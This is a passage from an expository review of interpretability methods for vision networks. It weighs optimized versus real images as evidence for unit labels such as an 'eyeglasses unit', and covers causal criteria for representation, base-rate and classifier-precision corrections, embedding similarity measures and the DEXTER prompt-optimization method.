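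Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks that had no wrong option to rule out. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in words. To help them, every participant received nine photographs, heatmaps of where the feature responded in each, and one optimized image. Because no one did the tasks without the optimized image, the results do not show what it contributed. Its inclusion shows that researchers who know this literature well still consider optimized images worth showing next to real ones.

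### How an ordinary network processes optimized images

An optimized image may activate a unit more strongly than any photograph but help people less. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is because the network processes the two differently. They show that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are unrelated to its normal behaviour. They also looked for a milder mismatch between visualizations and normal behaviour in an unaltered InceptionV1.

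They worked with the output units, because each of these stands for a known class, such as "cat". If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. For every layer, the team recorded the activations of all units and computed three average rank correlations:

- s, between photographs of the same class, such as two cats;
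- d, between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane;
- v, between photographs of a class and the optimized image for that class.

They then rescaled v, the optimized image's similarity to cat photographs, to (v − d)/(s − d). A value of 1 means that the optimized image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, with the invented values s = 0.5, d = 0.3 and v = 0.32, the result is 0.1.

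The similarity values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

If they are right, real and optimized images can look alike to a person even though the network processes them differently. A person may recognize a cat in both the photographs and the optimized image, while the network reaches a high "cat" activation through different intermediate features. Similarly, the glasses in the optimized image might excite the face classifier's unit through patterns of lines that real glasses do not contain.

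The conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. Photographs of one class share backgrounds as well as objects, so part of the similarity between two cat photographs comes from sofas and carpets. An optimized image that leaves out the background will score lower, even though defenders of the method want it left out. This could explain some of the shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain values near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. The test also covers only output units and one optimization method. A hidden-layer unit that responds to eyeglasses might give a different result, which a researcher could check by running the same comparison on photographs of glasses.

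### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better method could remove the problem, and they prove a limit on what such a method could do. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. They then suppose that the visualization works perfectly, giving the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values. They ask how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

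If a unit ranges from 0 to 1, the trivial strategy of always guessing the midpoint, 0.5, is never wrong by more than 0.5. By the theorem, no strategy for predicting a unit's activation from its visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f and every such strategy, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization on which the worst error is at least half the range. A visualization also cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

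This remains true if the researcher knows that f is a neural network, that it was trained in the standard way, or that it is piecewise linear. Guarantees require very strong assumptions. If f is known to change slowly from image to image, a visualization can settle the easier question. If f is known to be a straight-line function of a single input, its two end points determine it completely.

The result rules out a proof that works for every network. It does not show that visualizations mislead in most trained networks, because training might never produce the f′ in the theorem. The theorem also measures the error on the worst possible image, which could be one that no camera would ever take. It assumes that the researcher has only the two extreme images, whereas agreement by definition also uses photographs.

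A unit's activations on nine photographs, like its activations on nine optimized images, do not determine its activation on any other image, because different functions can give the same nine values. Photographs do have the advantage that a researcher can draw a random sample of them and estimate how the unit behaves on others from the same source. However, researchers usually look at the nine photographs that activate the unit most, which are not a random sample and so do not support such an estimate.

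Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always to combine them with real images from a dataset. They add that even the combination may be unreliable, because someone with access to a network can also manipulate which real images most strongly activate its neurons.

### Replies in defence of optimized images

Defenders of optimized images can answer that predicting activations on photographs is only one use for them. Borowski and colleagues note that their task does not test other applications, such as comparing networks. Some researchers want the image that produces the strongest possible response, and no collection of photographs is certain to contain it. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images optimized to excite chosen regions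 of the human visual cortex, as predicted by a network-based model of the brain. The researchers showed the images to volunteers in a scanner to validate the method.

Other researchers use optimized images to check a label they already have. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines directions in a network's activity that were trained to track concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It reports that the optimized images are sometimes hard to interpret but show exaggerated features of the right concept, consistent with the real examples. Recognizing an expected concept in an image is easier than working out from nothing what a unit detects. Participants in the prediction experiments were not told what to look for, so the results may understate how useful optimized images are as a check. But expecting a concept also makes a researcher more likely to see it in the image.

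A defender of optimized images can also object that the three human experiments comparing the two kinds of image all used the 2017 optimization method, and newer methods produce clearer pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study that gave people the covered-copies task on three networks, with images from the 2017 method, images from MACO, or no images. *VITAL* (2025) reports the best results for its own images in a similar choice task. But the MACO study had no condition with photographs, so it cannot show whether newer optimized images help people as much as photographs do. And if the clarity comes from a stronger image prior, a match with the photographs is weaker evidence of what the neuron represents.

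The most important reply is that the prediction experiments took both their real examples and their test photographs from ImageNet, so an optimized image could gain no advantage by showing something that ImageNet does not contain.

The limitation is more severe in CelebA, which contains only faces. Suppose a unit responds to any pair of dark circles side by side. The real images that activate it most would show people in sunglasses, and every further CelebA photograph would support the label "sunglasses". An image optimized from noise with a weak prior might show bare circles and reveal the mistake. The photographs are enough for someone who will use the classifier only on similar portraits, where the mistake may never matter. It would matter on drawings, masks or badly cropped pictures, where dark circles can appear without glasses.

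## The case that a label must also describe the unit's effect

Defenders and critics of optimized images disagree about how well images reveal what activates a unit. On a third view, even knowing exactly what activates it would not justify the label "eyeglasses unit". People who say that a unit represents eyeglasses usually also mean that the model uses a high activation as evidence of eyeglasses when it makes a prediction. Neither real nor optimized images can show this, since what activates a unit depends only on the network up to that unit's layer.

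### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, derives a definition from what people can do once they have a concept. They can sort things: someone with the concept of a metro can tell which transport systems are metros. They can also perform tasks: a child with the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben accordingly sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept:

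- Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the prediction.

Taken literally, the coactivation condition is too easy to meet, because a unit active on every face would meet it for eyeglasses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) avoids this problem in a similar two-part test for language models. Under that test, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

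The functional condition concerns the role of the concept, not the accuracy of the model. Freiesleben gives no formula, but for the face classifier one could be

share of the effect carried by the unit = 1 − Δ₀/Δ

where Δ is the average change in the "young" score when someone adds glasses to a face, and Δ₀ is the same change while the unit's activation stays fixed. As an invented example, suppose adding glasses normally lowers the score by 0.10. If it lowers the score by only 0.02 with the unit fixed, the unit carries 80% of the effect. If it still lowers the score by 0.09, the unit carries 10%, and the model gets most of its information about glasses elsewhere. If glasses never affect the score, no unit can meet the condition, however well it detects them.

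### Freiesleben's assessment of the evidence

Freiesleben accepts that neural networks predict well and thinks they probably learn some human concepts, along with others people do not use. He doubts that single units represent the human ones.

He has three objections to activation maximization as evidence. The image changes with the starting point, the objective and the random seed, so one image may not be typical of the unit. People tend to find the human concepts they expect, and may overlook textures the network uses. He considers the most serious problem to be that the image doesn't show the unit's functional role. He asks whether a classifier without its "cat head" unit would be any worse at recognizing cats.

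Agreement partly answers the objection about unrepresentative images, but it does not address the objection about functional role. If several optimized images and the top photographs all show glasses, the result does not depend on one random seed.

Freiesleben also examines network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a more systematic way to label units. It starts from photographs in which people have outlined concepts such as "airplane". For each channel, it compares the region of strongest activation, A, with the outlined region, C:

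IoU = (area in both A and C) / (area in A or C or both)

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues found that mixing the channels by a rotation reduced their alignment with human concepts, so the alignment was not just chance.

Freiesleben finds the scores themselves unimpressive. The best example units reach only about 0.30, and the method counts a unit as a detector if it scores at least 0.04. For two regions of 1,000 pixels each, a score of 0.30 means an overlap of about 460 pixels, and a score of 0.04 means about 77. Even in ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks tested, few units pass 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

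A low score can understate how well a channel matches its label. If a channel's strongest activations cover 100 pixels, all inside an outlined airplane of 1,000 pixels, the score is only 0.10 although every strong activation falls on the airplane. Freiesleben makes a stronger point when he notes that even a perfect score would establish only coactivation. He adds that removing units did mostly minor damage in a follow-up study, and infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units would probably do little harm. That does not follow, because if the 37 units duplicate one another, the rest can make up for the loss of any one.

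In his abstract, he concludes that the evidence indicates networks do not represent human concepts in individual units. He is more cautious in his discussion, where he calls the evidence for such units questionable and asks for more. The cautious version fits his arguments better, since they mostly show that researchers have tested the functional condition on few networks or not at all. He says he would change his mind if shown a network whose units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction.

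### Information, use and role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the functional condition further, first separating information present in a network from information the network uses. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Similarly, a unit's activation might reveal whether a face has glasses without affecting the "young" score.

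Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and different operations could explain the same change in behaviour. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. The brief silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the interrupted song does not show what the silenced region computes. To identify a role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to predict where an effect should appear and what should stay the same.

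For the eyeglasses unit, these distinctions add a fourth claim, about the unit's role, to the three that its label runs together:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does agreement provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about glasses | Activations differ between faces with and without glasses | In part, from the top photographs |
| Glasses raise the activation | Adding glasses to a face raises it | In part, from the optimized image |
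| The model uses the unit | Changing the activation changes the "young" score | No |
| The unit's role is to signal glasses | Changing the activation has the effect that adding or removing glasses would have | No |

Hu and colleagues do not set a fixed order for their principles, so a researcher could show that the model uses a unit before knowing what activates it. They also warn that every inference depends on the method of measurement, and cite feature visualization as a method whose images can have little to do with the model's computation. Agreement between real and optimized images offers some protection against this problem because it combines two procedures.

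Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" has three rungs: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to research on language models and stress that evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Activation maximization changes the image and measures the activation, so it provides evidence from an intervention about how images affect the unit. Agreement does not show even an association between the unit and the prediction, because nobody has measured the prediction.

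Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends partly on the disputed definitions. The annotators ranked claims by their verbs and read "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but a researcher who uses "encodes" to mean "detects" has not overstated anything.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* points out that interventions can identify the neurons a model relies on without establishing that a neuron encodes the intended concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from biology. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Similarly, showing that a face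 classifier uses a unit would not settle whether the unit represents "eyeglasses" or "dark circles".

### Making a label testable

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already criticized researchers for relying too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They write that images of a unit's preferred input encourage three assumptions: that the images are typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

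An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the assumption about typical behaviour can fail. Suppose a neuron responds to random noise, which looks like television static. The optimal input could be a plain grey square, because grey is the single most probable image under the noise distribution even though almost no sample looks like it. Comparing real and optimized images would show that the grey square is not typical of what the neuron responds to, but it would not expose a mistake about the neuron's part in the task.

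Leavitt and Morcos then strengthen a hypothesis step by step. Adapted to the eyeglasses unit, their steps look like this:

- Very weak: "The unit is fundamental to how the model handles glasses." No result could clearly refute this.
- Weak: "If glasses matter to the model, some unit will respond to them." This could turn out false, but finding such a unit means little without knowing how many would appear by chance.
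- Average: "If the model needs the unit, ablating it will lower accuracy."
- Strong: "Ablating units that respond to glasses will lower accuracy on faces with glasses, in proportion to how selectively each unit responds. If the information is instead spread over many units, removing a combination of them will do more damage than removing any single one."

Agreement between real and optimized images falls under the weak hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos consider the claim that an optimal image exists, or has certain qualities, technically falsifiable but not strong. Their strong hypothesis also addresses duplicates, which Freiesleben's argument about the airplane units overlooks.

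The field has moved partly toward the view that a label must also describe the unit's effect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal methods come closer to falsifiability, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a fully falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and that current work often lacks these.

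### Defining representation by detection

One can also reject the requirement that a label describe the unit's effect, and let "represents" mean "detects". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which deals with vision models, cites a common practical criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. Whether the network uses that activation is then a separate question.

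Oikarinen and colleagues consider input-based and output-based explanations equally important and think an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly in different words. For example, the same unit could be labeled "eyeglasses" on the input side and "looks older" on the output side.

The detection definition is more practical for someone who wants to reuse a network. If they retrain only the final layers of the face classifier to predict hair colour, a unit that responds to glasses still responds to them in the same way, but under Freiesleben's conditions it may stop representing them. He could reply that representing is a relation between a part and a prediction, so it should change when the prediction does. Even so, someone reusing the network needs to know what its units detect, regardless of how the current output depends on them.

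Treating a unit as a pure detector also has a drawback, because a pure detector can never be wrong. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a brain area that responds to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If representing means only carrying information, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we say what the area is for. Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be able to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that a representation carry information, that the model use it, and that it be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last requirement.

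In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) ties having a concept to activation patterns and to some grasp of how concepts relate, such as that cats have fur. He thinks networks show signs of both, but he calls the methods for detecting particular concepts unreliable, since a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. He is therefore more guarded than Freiesleben suggests in presenting him as an opponent who finds the existing methods compelling evidence for concepts in single units.

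Räz does think that combining independent methods would help "to some extent". This is the triangulation argument again, but his example pairs optimized images with concept activation vectors instead of top photographs. A concept activation vector is the direction in a layer's activity that separates examples of a concept from random images, and the method tests how closely that direction aligns with a predicted class. His combination therefore includes some evidence about the output, which agreement between optimized images and photographs does not provide, but that evidence concerns a whole layer, not a single unit.

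### The eyeglasses unit under both definitions

Four invented units show where the definitions part:

| What is true of the unit | Detection | Freiesleben's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses raise its activation, and it carries most of their effect on the "young" score | Represents glasses | Represents glasses |
| Glasses raise its activation, but the score ignores it | Represents glasses | Does not |
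| Glasses raise its activation, and other units duplicate it | Represents glasses | Depends on whether one removes or raises it |
| Lined skin raises its activation, and people with glasses often have lined skin | May pass as a glasses unit | Does not, since adding glasses leaves it unchanged |

The dispute over the unit that does not affect the score is about the meaning of "represents", since both sides can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the word applies. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that researchers who use the term for information, for usable information or for information in use may not be disagreeing at all, and that none of these meanings is more correct than the others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise says researchers should specify whether they claim that a representation forms or that the model uses it.

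The lined-skin unit is different because a test of detection might only classify photographs by the unit's activation, while Freiesleben's conditions require adding glasses to faces. A careful supporter of the detection definition would also add glasses, so this case is a stronger objection to a loose test of detection than to the definition.

People can disagree about the facts when someone infers that a model uses a feature because one of its units detects it. Baker and colleagues say many researchers assume that a system probably uses information that is present, relevant and easy to read, which is reasonable but not always right. Someone who makes that assumption predicts that holding the eyeglasses unit fixed will shrink the effect of glasses on the "young" score, while someone who shares Freiesleben's scepticism about single units predicts little change.

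The assumption also affects how strongly a match supports a label. In the earlier Bayes example, an independent match raised the probability that glasses activate the unit to 57%. Suppose that half of all units that respond to glasses also carry a substantial part of the effect of glasses on the score. The probability that the label is right in Freiesleben's sense is then 0.57 × 0.5, or about 29%. More images could push the 57% towards 100%, but the probability that the label is right would never pass 50% without an experiment that measures the output.

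## How agreement is judged

The arguments so far depend on someone being able to tell whether a unit's real and optimized images show the same thing. Usually a researcher judges this by looking at both sets. But a person who has just seen 20 photographs of people in glasses is likely to find glasses in a blurry optimized image too, and any two sets of faces have a lot in common. To interpret a match, a researcher needs to know how often the same judge would report a match if the unit had nothing to do with the concept.

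A group of people, a classifier trained to detect an attribute, or a model that measures image similarity can judge whether the real and optimized images agree. Each makes different mistakes, but the results from any of them must be compared with a base rate.

### Base rates and enrichment

Suppose a researcher has 20 top real images and 20 optimized images for the eyeglasses unit in the running example, and counts the glasses in each set. The numbers are invented:

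| Images of the unit | Showing glasses | Comparison images | Showing glasses | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top real images | 18 of 20 (90%) | Random CelebA photographs | 6% | 0.90 / 0.06 = 15 |
| Optimized images | 16 of 20 (80%) | Output of the same generator with no target unit | 10% | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 |

Enrichment is the rate in the unit's images divided by the base rate. The optimized images need their own base rate because this generator produces glasses more often than CelebA contains them. Dividing the optimized images' 80% by CelebA's 6% would give an enrichment of about 13, which is too high because the generator adds some of those glasses regardless of the unit. The untargeted images should use the same starting points and number of steps as the optimized images, so that only the target differs.

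Comparing a unit's top real images with random photographs is not enough, because unusual photographs may rank high for many units at once, and glasses could be common among them. If glasses appeared in 30% of the top images for other units in the same layer, they would be only 3 times as common in the eyeglasses unit's top images as in those of the other units, even though they are 15 times as common as in random photographs.

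The maximum possible enrichment also depends on the concept's base rate. It is about 17 for a base rate of 6%, but only 2.4 for Male, which applies to about 42% of CelebA faces. Researchers should therefore report the rates themselves and not rank units by enrichment across concepts.

Two further mistakes can inflate the result. If all 20 optimized images start from the same average face, they may be nearly the same picture, in which case 16 matches out of 20 are closer to one independent observation than to 16. A researcher who checks all 40 CelebA attributes and reports the most enriched one will also find something for almost any unit. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the label from the photographs and then counting only that concept in the optimized images.

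### People as judges

People can judge agreement by naming what they see or by comparing the images directly. To compare names, a researcher shows the photographs to one group and the optimized images to another, so that the photographs can't influence how people interpret the optimized images. Each person writes down what the images have in common. The researcher counts the units that both groups gave the same name, then repeats the count with each unit's photographs paired with another unit's optimized images to estimate how often names match by chance. If people often write "hair" when they see faces, many of these mismatched pairs will agree too.

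To compare the images directly, a judge could look at one unit's photographs beside four sets of optimized images and try to pick the only set that belongs to the same unit. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This design needs no shared vocabulary, but a judge can succeed by matching colours or poses without recognizing any concept.

In both designs, the judges should not know which unit the images represent or what label the researcher expects. The researcher should also mix in random photographs and untargeted generator output to learn how often judges report glasses in images that were not selected or optimized for any unit.

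Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, used a design close to the naming design. The study tested ten units of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Bocini chose units that responded selectively to concepts such as fire, sailboats and Donald Trump. The study showed 110 people clean photographs, distorted photographs and images optimized with DeepDream, an early form of activation maximization with a weak image prior, in random order. Participants typed two answers for each image. Agreement between people was 0.79 on clean photographs and 0.21 on optimized images.

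The Trump unit's activation separated photographs of Trump from other photographs almost perfectly, and people recognized him in about 65% of the distorted photographs. Nobody recognized him in the optimized images, although these activated the unit most strongly. Bocini concludes that the optimization had found low-level patterns with no meaning to people. Alternatively, DeepDream may just produce poor images, and another method might have produced a recognizable face for the same unit. People's failure to recognize an optimized image therefore leaves the unit's label unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is wrong.

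The wording of the question and the scoring rule can change what such a study shows. Bocini's thesis gives the question in two forms. In one, participants name the main object, person or text in the image. In the other, they say whether the image contains a named concept, which reveals the expected answer. The scoring rule also accepted any answer that was part of the expected word. In the running example, this rule would accept "eye" for "eyeglasses", so a participant who noticed only the eyes would count as having seen glasses.

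Another problem is that human studies usually show only the images that activate a unit most. The label "face" would pass such a test for every unit in a CelebA classifier, because it would describe all of their top images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how well a label fits a unit's activations across all inputs. Importance sampling, which selects the inputs most informative for the estimate, cut the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling.

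People also judge some concepts more consistently than others. In the labeling test by Wu and colleagues, the few disagreements about eyeglasses were all edge cases in the definition. Disagreements about the label "Young" were far more common, and they cannot all be edge cases in the same sense, because age has no natural dividing line. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether a unit's images show young people.

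### Counting a concept with a classifier

An attribute classifier can process far more images than people can. The researcher trains it on labeled photographs, measures its errors on photographs it was not trained on, and runs it on the unit's real images, its optimized images and all the control sets. The classifier's input does not include which unit the images come from, but the researcher has this information and should therefore choose the attribute and the decision threshold before counting.

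Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, used this procedure to compare real images with images generated without a target. They trained image generators on CelebA, produced 10,000 faces at a time, and ran one classifier on both the generated faces and real validation photographs. They tested whether the generators changed how often each attribute appeared. A researcher needs to know this to choose a base rate for optimized images.

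The average change fell as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes such as Eyeglasses and Bald, but never below 3.25 points for attributes such as Young and Smiling. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by where the classifier's threshold lies. Few faces are halfway between wearing glasses and not wearing them, so a slight change in the images reclassifies few faces. Many faces are close to the threshold for Young, so the same change reclassifies many more. If optimized portraits have slightly smoother skin than photographs, a classifier could label many more of them as young even if the unit has nothing to do with age.

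The small change for eyeglasses applies to generators trained on CelebA and sampled without constraints. A generator trained on other photographs can have a very different base rate, so a researcher still has to measure it.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Even a classifier that is almost always right can be a poor judge of a rare concept. Zhang and colleagues report these figures for one of their two CelebA classifiers:

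| Attribute | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 99.5% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Bald | 98.8% | 67.0% | 85.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged faces that have the attribute, and recall is the share of faces with the attribute that the classifier flags. The two accuracies are nearly equal, but a third of the faces flagged as bald are not labeled bald in CelebA.

If π is the base rate, r the recall, and f the share of faces without the attribute that the classifier wrongly flags, then

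precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The published figures imply that π is about 7% for eyeglasses and 2% for baldness, and that f is about 0.3% and 0.9%. Out of 1,000 faces, about 21 are bald, and the classifier finds 18 of them. It also flags about 9 of the other 979. Those 9 mistakes are few compared with 979 faces but many compared with 18. With r and f unchanged, precision would vary with the base rate as follows:

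| Base rate | Precision for eyeglasses | Precision for baldness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86% | 66% |
| 7% | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99% |

The classifier's precision is 95.9% for eyeglasses and 67.0% for baldness, partly because baldness is rarer and partly because the classifier has higher error rates on it. Precision for eyeglasses would still be 86% if they were as rare as baldness, and making baldness as common as eyeglasses would raise its precision only to 88%.

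For agreement, this means that false positives distort the control set more than the unit's own images. Suppose the classifier flags 15 of a unit's 20 top images as bald, and 2.6% of random photographs. Dividing gives an enrichment of about 29. A researcher can correct each rate for the classifier's errors with

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

which gives 88% and 2.0%, and raises the enrichment to about 44. For the eyeglasses unit, the same correction only changes the enrichment from 15 to about 16.

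The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on every set of images, but this can be false for a unit's top images. If a unit responds to hair pulled tightly back from the forehead, its top images will show people the classifier is likely to mistake for bald, and it might flag most of them even though none are. A person looking at the flagged images would notice the mistake, so even an automated count needs some human checking.

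The figures also measure agreement with CelebA's labels, which Wu and colleagues' audit found unreliable for baldness. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people's judgments matched only 72% of the CelebA annotations they checked. A face classifier and a judge that both learned from these labels may have learned the same mistakes. If so, the judge will confirm a "bald" label for a unit that detects whatever CelebA's annotators mislabeled as baldness.

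A general vision-language model can be used without training it on CelebA, but it also makes errors. Zhang and colleagues asked the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-Vision about each attribute and got an average accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 91.7% for their other trained classifier. Llama scored below 70% on Young and several other attributes with no clear boundary. Larger and newer models may do better, but a researcher would have to measure their error rates for the concept being studied before relying on them.

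### Measuring similarity with an embedding model

An embedding model turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that images with similar content have similar lists. This makes it possible to compare two sets without naming a concept. If R is the set of top real images, O the set of optimized images, and e(x) the embedding of image x scaled to length 1, their mean cosine similarity is

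S(R, O) = (1 / |R||O|) Σᵣ Σₒ e(r) · e(o)

where the sums run over every photograph r in R and every optimized image o in O. With 20 images in each set, the formula averages 400 comparisons. Each one has a maximum of 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction.

For faces, the raw score says little, because most of what the model measures is that both pictures show a face. As an invented example, suppose any two portraits have a similarity of 0.70, and two portraits that both include glasses have 0.75. With the rates from the enrichment example, the scores would be:

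| Sets compared | Pairs in which both show glasses | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's photographs and its optimized images | 72% | 0.7360 |
| Random photographs and the unit's optimized images | 4.8% | 0.7024 |
| Unit's photographs and untargeted generator output | 9% | 0.7045 |
| Random photographs and untargeted generator output | 0.6% | 0.7003 |

A score of 0.736 looks high, but two sets that have nothing to do with the unit already score 0.700. Let R₀ be the random photographs and O₀ the untargeted output. A better measure is

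D = S(R, O) − S(R₀, O) − S(R, O₀) + S(R₀, O₀)

which comes to 0.029 here. If μ stands for the average embedding of a set, D equals (μ_R − μ_R₀) · (μ_O − μ_O₀). It is large only if the unit's photographs differ from random ones in the same way that its optimized images differ from untargeted ones. The researcher can then compute D with other units' optimized images and see whether the unit's own images come out on top.

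An embedding score such as D can show that two sets share something unusual, but it does not identify the shared concept. D could be just as large if both sets consisted mostly of grey-haired men without glasses, so a person or a classifier has to identify what the sets share.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, avoids raw scores in another way. It compares the images that most activate each neuron with images regenerated from a short verbal hypothesis about that neuron. For each kind of image, it measures how similar every neuron's images are to every other neuron's, then correlates the two tables. The correlation does not change if the regenerated images share a style that raises every similarity by the same amount. But the method evaluates a population of neurons at once, so it does not establish whether any one neuron's images agree.

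Similarity scores may not match what people see. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as one they had viewed. Higher CLIP similarity predicted more "same" answers when the program built the scene from the places where that viewer had looked, but not when it used random places. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports that CLIP gave low scores to some pairs of video frames and utterances that people matched correctly. Comparing each pair with wrong alternatives made the score easier to interpret, because it then approximated the chance that CLIP would pick the right pair out of four.

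Work on automatic labeling ran into the base-rate problem earlier. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to choose a label for a unit from a list of words. One of their scores was

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that the word t describes all the unit's top images B, and λ is a constant. They estimated p(t) by averaging the same probability over the top images of the other units in the layer. A word such as "face" that fits every unit therefore loses most of its advantage.

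The correct label is known for each output unit of an ImageNet classifier. A refined version of this score chose it 76.8% of the time, averaged over four image collections, while a plain cosine similarity between the unit's activations and CLIP's scores for the word chose it 10.4% of the time. A score based on ranks, which has no base-rate term, reached 68.4%, so that term does not explain the whole improvement.

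Oikarinen and Weng also found that CLIP could supply the right label when no image showed the concept. Using an image collection without dogs or birds, their method correctly labeled 46 of 118 dog-breed units and 22 of 59 bird-species units. This is useful for finding labels but a risk when using CLIP to judge agreement, because a high CLIP score for "eyeglasses" does not guarantee that the images contain eyeglasses.

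### DEXTER: images from optimized prompts

Carnemolla and colleagues used human judges, CLIP scores and text similarity to evaluate DEXTER, their method for producing optimized images from prompts. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an incomplete sentence, such as "a picture of a" followed by a blank, and puts a trainable list of 768 numbers in front of it.
2. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills in the blank. BERT itself does not change, but the trainable numbers influence which word it picks.
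3. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence.
4. The classifier processes the image, which gives the activation of the target unit.
5. The program works out how a change in the trainable numbers would affect that activation, adjusts them to raise it, and repeats the process.

Choosing a word is normally an all-or-nothing step with no gradient. DEXTER replaces it with an approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which lets the program trace the activation back to the trainable numbers. The signal is very weak by the time it has passed through the image generator, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second term. For a hidden unit with activation a and a single blank, the program minimizes

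−a − log s(y)

where y is the best word found so far and s(y) is the probability BERT gives it. A word becomes the new y only if its average result over all its attempts beats the old one, which prevents a single lucky image from deciding the outcome.

With several blanks and the second term, the classifier predicted the target class for an average of 75.4% of the generated images across 30 ImageNet classes. Without the second term, it did so for only 11.8%. Prompting Stable Diffusion with just the class name achieved 64.7%, so the optimization added about 11 percentage points. The results varied widely between classes.

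Carnemolla and colleagues recruited 100 people online to test whether generated images matched what the classifier responds to in photographs. The test used hidden units in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, so it comes close to directly testing agreement between real and optimized images. Participants saw a photograph with a heatmap marking the region the classifier attended to, next to an image generated for the same unit. They said whether the generated image resembled the marked region in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, in several of these ways, or not at all.

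The images came either from DEXTER or from DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method that does not produce readable prompts. People more often reported conceptual similarity (shared content or context) for DEXTER's images and perceptual similarity (such as shape, colour or texture) for DiffExplainer's. DEXTER's images also received fewer "none" answers. The overall difference in answers was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

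Separating the two kinds of similarity is useful because a brown blanket can match a dog's colour and texture without showing a dog. Conceptual similarity is the kind that matters for a label such as "eyeglasses". But the study does not describe any mismatched pairs, in which people would compare a marked region with an image generated for another unit. People had seven ways to report a resemblance and only one to report none, so they would probably have found some similarity in many of those pairs too. The results therefore support the claim that DEXTER's images match the photographs conceptually more often than DiffExplainer's, but they do not show how far the match exceeds chance. DEXTER also builds its images from words, so they will tend to show something nameable whatever the unit responds to.

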